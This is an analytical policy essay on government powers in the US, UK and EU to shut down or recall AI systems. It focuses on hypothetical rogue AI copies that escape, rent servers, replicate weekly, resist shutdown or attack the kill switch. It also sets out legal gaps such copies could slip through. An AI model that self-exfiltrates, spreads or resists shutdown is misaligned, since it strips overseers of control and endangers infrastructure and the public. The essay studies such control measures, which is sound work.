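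A company that defied an emergency order could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, and up to $2 million a day for other violations. A model earning $36.5 billion a year brings in $100 million a day, five times the maximum penalty, so paying might cost the company less than complying. The secretary would have to give notice and offer a hearing before imposing a penalty. The bill also lets the attorney general ask for a court order, which would put more pressure on the company.

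An order would take effect immediately. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Inspectors would then check that the company had complied. The deadline for reporting an incident is much looser, at 15 days after the company learns of it. Copies that doubled every week would more than quadruple in that time.

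The bill's main weakness for a recall is that the secretary can give orders only to "the covered entity at issue". If a copy is running on somebody else's server, that entity is presumably the developer, which cannot switch the server off. The large American cloud in the earlier example might be covered because of the AI services it sells, but the bill does not clearly let the secretary order it to stop another company's model. The small European hosts would earn too little to be covered, as would the mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' scenario, which runs its licensed model in a shared data centre.

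An order would work against a rogue program that sends its requests to a developer's own model, because the developer could cut off the program's access. An order would also help when a developer cannot tell which of its own instances are misbehaving. In both cases the developer already controls the machines, and the main obstacle is its reluctance to lose revenue.

Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It went to committee and appears not to have advanced since. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to have a shutdown capability, which is much easier to support than an actual outage.

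### Emergency powers the United States already has

American presidents have had some power to close communications networks since 1934. Section 606 of title 47 of the United States Code lets a president close radio stations after proclaiming a national emergency. Satellite links use radio, so this power could cover a rogue copy that connects by satellite. The president can close wire communication facilities, which carry most internet traffic, only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war involving the United States.

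This condition fits a rogue copy badly. A president who proclaimed a threat of war to close cables might alarm the governments whose help they needed for a recall. It is also unclear whether a data centre counts as a facility for wire communication. If it doesn't, the president could cut a copy's connection but not switch off the machine it ran on.

Officials have sometimes stretched other laws. According to Lieu's office, the Department of Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. This account comes from the sponsors, who were arguing for a new power. If it is accurate, the government was willing to stop a leading company's products and found a legal way to do it. But the order went to a developer that controlled its models, while Colgan and colleagues' doubts concern systems that have escaped.

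### The British proposals

Britain's debate was over the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules protecting essential services from cyberattack. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a clause, sponsored by eleven other MPs from several parties, that would have let ministers take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or AI systems. The campaign group ControlAI backed it. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* quotes ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, as arguing that Britain is "not truly sovereign on AI if it can't pull the plug" on threats within its borders.

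Under the clause in the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a minister could act only with reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important network. The compromise would also have to pose a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. The minister could therefore act before such harm occurred.

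Sobel's clause covers preparation in more detail than the American bill. Data centres that train or run AI systems would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, an operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. Breaching these requirements would be an offence, and if a minister suspected one, officials could close the premises or turn off the systems.

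The operator could then apply to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, or order compensation. The minister would have to report any shutdown order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. Compensation could matter as much to a recall as the power to order a shutdown, because a data centre's owner would have less reason to resist an order if they might be paid for lost business.

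However, the clause's definitions leave a gap. The clause covers an AI system that a data centre has "used or deployed", which means made available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services. A rogue copy that rents a server for its own purposes is not available to anybody, so the clause may not cover it. The government could argue that the copy is the same system as the product the public uses, but the server's owner might dispute that in court. A better definition would cover any AI system running on the data centre's machines.

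MPs debated the bill on 16 June 2026. They voted on three amendments, but not on Sobel's, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the idea in the House of Lords on 1 September with his own amendment. According to TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, he said that Britain's security services and regulators had "no specific agile statutory mechanism" to compel a shutdown. He called the proposal a "vital safety net" that would stop a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure.

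Ministers do have a slower, more general power under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary regulations in a serious emergency, including regulations that confiscate property or prohibit particular activities. They did not use it even during the Covid pandemic. A minister might be able to use the Act to close a data centre, but would have to draft the regulations during the crisis and would have no rehearsed procedure for carrying them out.

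### The government's refusal and the bill since then

The government rejected the idea on 11 September. It reasoned that a block in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or develop the same models abroad, according to the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that companies were responsible for making their products safe. Officials were still considering whether the most serious risks needed further targeted measures.

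A month later the government moved some way towards its critics' position. On 12 October it announced that it would explore strengthening the bill, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). It also said that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were working on how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents, and that it wanted organisations to identify and report near misses.

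Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the UK government tabled an amendment meant to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes what seems to be the same clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Neither account mentions a power to shut anything down. The change could help with detection and attribution, but someone else would still have to order a shutdown.

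The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill would require regulated organisations, including data-centre operators, to give notice of a serious incident within 24 hours of learning of it and a fuller report within 72 hours. Copies that double every week would grow by only about 10% in the first 24 hours, so this early notice may be more useful for a recall than anything in the bill that mentions AI.

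### Copies running on British soil

The government's reasoning is a sound objection to a kill switch that blocks British users' access to AI models. Most leading models run in American data centres, so blocking access from Britain would not make them any less dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that switching off access in an emergency "will do little to protect you". But he thought it better to have kill switches than not, according to Arab48, and wanted British politicians to concentrate on persuading the United States to slow AI development.

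The reasoning is weaker for a rogue copy on a server in London. British officials can physically reach that machine, and switching it off stops whatever the copy is doing, including any attack on British hospitals. If all the copies are still in Britain, switching them all off also ends the spread.

If the copies have already spread to many countries, a country acting alone achieves much less. Suppose Britain hosts 5% of the copies, and their number doubles every week. Removing every British copy would set back worldwide growth by about 12 hours (log₂(1/0.95) ≈ 0.07 doublings), so the government could fairly say that this would not solve the problem.

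But if twenty countries each host 5% of the copies and each makes the same argument, all the copies will survive, even though together the countries could remove every one. A country without a quick way to order a shutdown may also attract copies from countries that have one. The government's reasoning therefore supports seeking agreement with other countries, and Britain would need its own power to order shutdowns to carry out its part.

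Critics also doubted that the switch would be used in time, Arab48 reports, because investigators took months to discover some of the AI attacks, and by then the break-ins were largely over. Unlike a finished attack, a rogue copy that keeps itself running would still be there when investigators found it, but the delay would have given it time to spread.

### What recall means in European law

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model from the market. The Commission may first discuss the problem with the provider and can make any promises the provider offers legally binding. It can fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $36.5 billion, the maximum fine would be about $1.1 billion.

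The Act takes its vocabulary from product safety law. Withdrawing an AI system means preventing its further supply. Recalling one means getting it returned to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use after the provider has made it available to "deployers", the people and organisations that use it under their own authority. The Act defines these terms for AI systems, but Article 93 applies them to models, where they probably have the same general meaning.

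A rogue copy has no customer who could return it, and the provider never supplied it to the owner of the machine it runs on. Even if the provider took its model off the market and disabled every licensed installation, all twenty copies in the earlier example would keep running. To shut them down, a European government would have to rely on other laws that apply to the hosts.

TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, praises the European approach because Article 55 of the Act requires continuous testing, monitoring and incident reporting and has no "red button". That is true of Article 55, but Article 93 comes closer to a red button. It suits a dangerous product that a company is still selling, and using it early could prevent an escape.

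| Power | Who must act | When officials can use it | Effect on a copy on a rented server |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | A large AI company | After a covered incident | None, unless the copy relies on the company's own service |
| 47 U.S.C. 606, wire communication | Owners of wire facilities | After the president proclaims a war or threat of war | Could disconnect it |
| Sobel's clause (not adopted) | Data-centre operators | When an AI-related compromise poses a catastrophic risk | Could stop it, if the copy fits the definition |
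| Article 93 of the EU AI Act | The model's provider | When the Commission thinks it necessary and appropriate | None, unless the copy relies on the provider's own service |

### Deciding the response in advance

An official with the legal power to order a shutdown still has to decide how much to shut down. Gruetzemacher's May 2026 framework divides responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 covers anything up to closing a single data centre. Class 1 includes shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network, and Class 2 is a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power.

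He expects a large step from Class 0 to Class 1. An AI system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many, so there will seldom be a case for closing just two or three. This argument is doubtful for copies that rent their own accounts, since hosts can close those accounts one at a time in any number of buildings. It is more plausible for copies hidden among ordinary customers' systems.

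Gruetzemacher's framework also separates automatic responses from those that people must authorise. A circuit breaker acts without a human decision, as when American stock exchanges halt trading after a steep fall or a nuclear reactor shuts itself down. Circuit breakers suit accidents, such as AI systems reacting to one another too quickly for people to intervene, because separating the systems usually ends the danger. Gruetzemacher thinks that companies and governments could install them now with little political difficulty.

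For a system that resists, he recommends a ladder of increasingly severe measures, an idea borrowed from nuclear strategy. Each higher step would need approval from more senior officials and would stay in force until investigators had verified that the threat was gone. A breaker that reset itself quickly would be dangerous, because the system could wait for the reset and then carry on.

This ladder should cover rogue copies, which creates a timing problem. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period when a capable system has escaped but has not yet spread or secured backup computers. A recall would be cheapest then, but higher steps require approval from senior people who may take days to convince. One solution would be to automate the lowest steps, even against a hostile system. A host could suspend a suspicious account within minutes and restore it the next day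 if the alarm was false.

### Making a shutdown easier to survive

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if they know their country can cope with it. He would first secure food, medical supplies and backup power, since a long outage could interrupt all three. The decision rule used earlier supports his argument, because halving the collateral cost halves the probability of a real threat needed to justify a shutdown, from 0.56% to 0.28% in the $50 billion example.

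He offers no evidence that leaders behave this way, but the British benefits shutdown in November fits his claim. Regular payments continued, so the public could cope without the online services for a few days. Leaders might have chosen differently if pensioners had gone unpaid.

Gruetzemacher calls these measures politically tractable, unlike proposals to slow AI development, but he also writes that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a catastrophe. Governments may neglect preparation for the same reason they delay a shutdown, because both require sacrifices now to protect against something that may never happen. Better supplies also wouldn't stop a foreign government from keeping its copy, and they might make officials too willing to act on weak evidence.

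### When past damage triggers the response

Gruetzemacher suggests setting a damage threshold for each incident to decide when a severe response is justified. Officials would move to Class 1 or Class 2 once the harm to society was of the same order of magnitude as the harm the response would do. This keeps a government from doing far more harm than the incident it is trying to stop. However, if the threshold counts only damage already done, the response to a growing threat will come late.

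Suppose twenty copies each do $1 million of damage a week, their number doubles weekly, and a shutdown would cost $1 billion. The total damage would pass $1 billion in the sixth week, when 640 copies would be running. The seventh week would add $1.28 billion, more than all the previous weeks combined. Even if officials acted once the damage reached $100 million, a tenth of the shutdown's cost, they would wait until the third week, when there would be 80 copies.

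They could instead compare the cost of a shutdown with the damage still to come. Without one, the copies would do $5.1 billion of damage in their first eight weeks. A first-day shutdown that would avert 90% of that damage would be worth ordering if the chance that the threat was real exceeded about 22%.

A threshold based on past damage works even worse if the cost of a shutdown grows with the number of copies. Suppose each copy sits in a different shared building that costs $30 million to close. While the copies keep doubling, the damage done so far never exceeds 7% of the cost of closing all the buildings, so it might never reach the threshold. Yet closing the first twenty would have cost only $600 million, which would have been worth paying if the chance of a real threat was above about 13%.

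Gruetzemacher may not intend the threshold to work this way. Elsewhere he writes that the threat must exceed the near-certain cost of a Class 2 response, and a threat includes future harm. His framework would be clearer if he used that wording throughout.

Past damage is still worth looking at because investigators can measure it. Forecasts of future damage are easier to dispute, and an official could inflate one to justify a shutdown. A compromise is to act on early events that investigators can confirm, such as a system gaining access to its own weights or copying itself to an outside server. The American bill includes some triggers of this kind, which is one of its strengths.

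### Objections to prepared powers

A government with a kill switch might use it because of a false alarm. The American bill would give the power to the secretary of homeland security, who in November relayed a theory that superintelligence had caused several unrelated outages. The secretary would have to consult two colleagues but would not need their agreement. Gruetzemacher considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would do so much harm.

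Supporters can reply that officials could first slow a model or isolate one machine, and save costlier steps, up to shutting down everything, for when they had better evidence. This works only if they can easily reverse the early steps and are willing to do so. Sobel's clause also allows compensation, which the American bill does not mention. Compensation would repay some of the victims of a mistake, and would make officials more careful if they had to find the money.

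The ThoughtSpot executive makes a related objection in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*. He argues that a large organisation may run thousands of connected models and services, so shutting them all down to stop one agent would do more harm than the agent. However, both the American bill and Sobel's clause would let officials stop a single AI system. He would rather companies knew exactly which systems each agent could reach and could revoke its access. That is good advice for a company's own agents, but a company cannot revoke the access of a copy that has left its network.

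Political abuse is harder to guard against. A government could threaten to shut down a company that criticised it, or switch off AI services before an election. Iran's leaders cut off the internet to protect their own rule. In 2010, critics of an American cybersecurity bill warned that it would give the president an "internet kill switch". After Egypt's government shut down the internet during protests in January 2011, the bill's sponsors added an explicit ban on doing the same, but the bill never became law.

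Both 2026 proposals provide some protection against abusive shutdown orders by requiring a report to the legislature and allowing a challenge in court, although an American company might have to stay shut down while judges considered its case. The American bill also exempts non-public information that companies submit from freedom of information laws, which would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether an order was justified. Neither proposal makes orders expire automatically. If an order lapsed after a few days unless a judge renewed it, officials could still act quickly, but they could not prolong an abusive shutdown on their own.

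A third worry is that an attacker could take over the switch. Equipment that can shut down every large data centre in Britain would be an attractive target for a hostile state, a criminal gang or the rogue AI itself. An attacker might use it to cause an outage, or disable it so that a real shutdown order had no effect. Gruetzemacher recommends that a compromised breaker disconnect the system by default. That would stop an attacker who wants to keep the AI running, but it would help one who wants an outage, because they would only need to damage the breaker.

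The danger is smaller if the switch cannot be operated remotely. A minister could send an authenticated order over a secure line, and two staff at the data centre could check it before cutting the power. This might take an hour, which matters little if the copies double every few days. It would also stop someone with one stolen password from shutting down the whole country. Regular drills like those in Sobel's clause would show whether the staff could carry out the order.

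Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supported the new powers but said they would solve only half the problem, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. He argued that relying on foreign technology companies already gives them and their governments an effective kill switch over British infrastructure. His company would gain if British customers moved away from foreign clouds. Dependence on foreign companies does have an advantage in a recall, because one American company could stop copies in many countries at once.

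### How firmly commitments bind

Governments might not need new powers if AI companies reliably kept promises to stop. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards. It made the change in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

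The promise was meant to hold even when stopping would hurt the company, and losing ground to competitors is a large part of that harm. Anthropic could withdraw it because nobody else had the authority to enforce it. This suggests that a company's promise about a future shutdown may not last until it is needed, and it supports the claim in the refusal argument that competition weakens the will to stop.

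This evidence is limited because the promise was about developing new models, and stopping rogue copies of an old one would not necessarily put a company behind its rivals. Announcing the change was also more honest than leaving in place a promise the company did not expect to honour. Six months later, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, even though the promise no longer bound it. A company's promises may predict its behaviour less well than the pressure it is under at the time.

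A law is harder to abandon than a company policy, since the legislature must vote to repeal it. But a law can grant a power without requiring anyone to use it. Under the American bill, the secretary "may" order a shutdown, Sobel's clause would give a minister powers but no duty to use them, and the European Commission may request a recall but doesn't have to. An official who feared blame for an outage could legally decline to act under any of the three.

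A stronger law would require a limited response after a defined event. For example, a host that received confirmed evidence of a rogue copy might have to suspend the account within an hour unless a named official ordered otherwise. The official would then have to take responsibility for keeping the copy running, whereas now the person who orders a shutdown has to justify it. This rule would suit rented accounts, where a mistake is easy to correct. Few governments would accept it for a cloud region or a national network, so the costliest shutdowns would still depend on someone being willing to order them.
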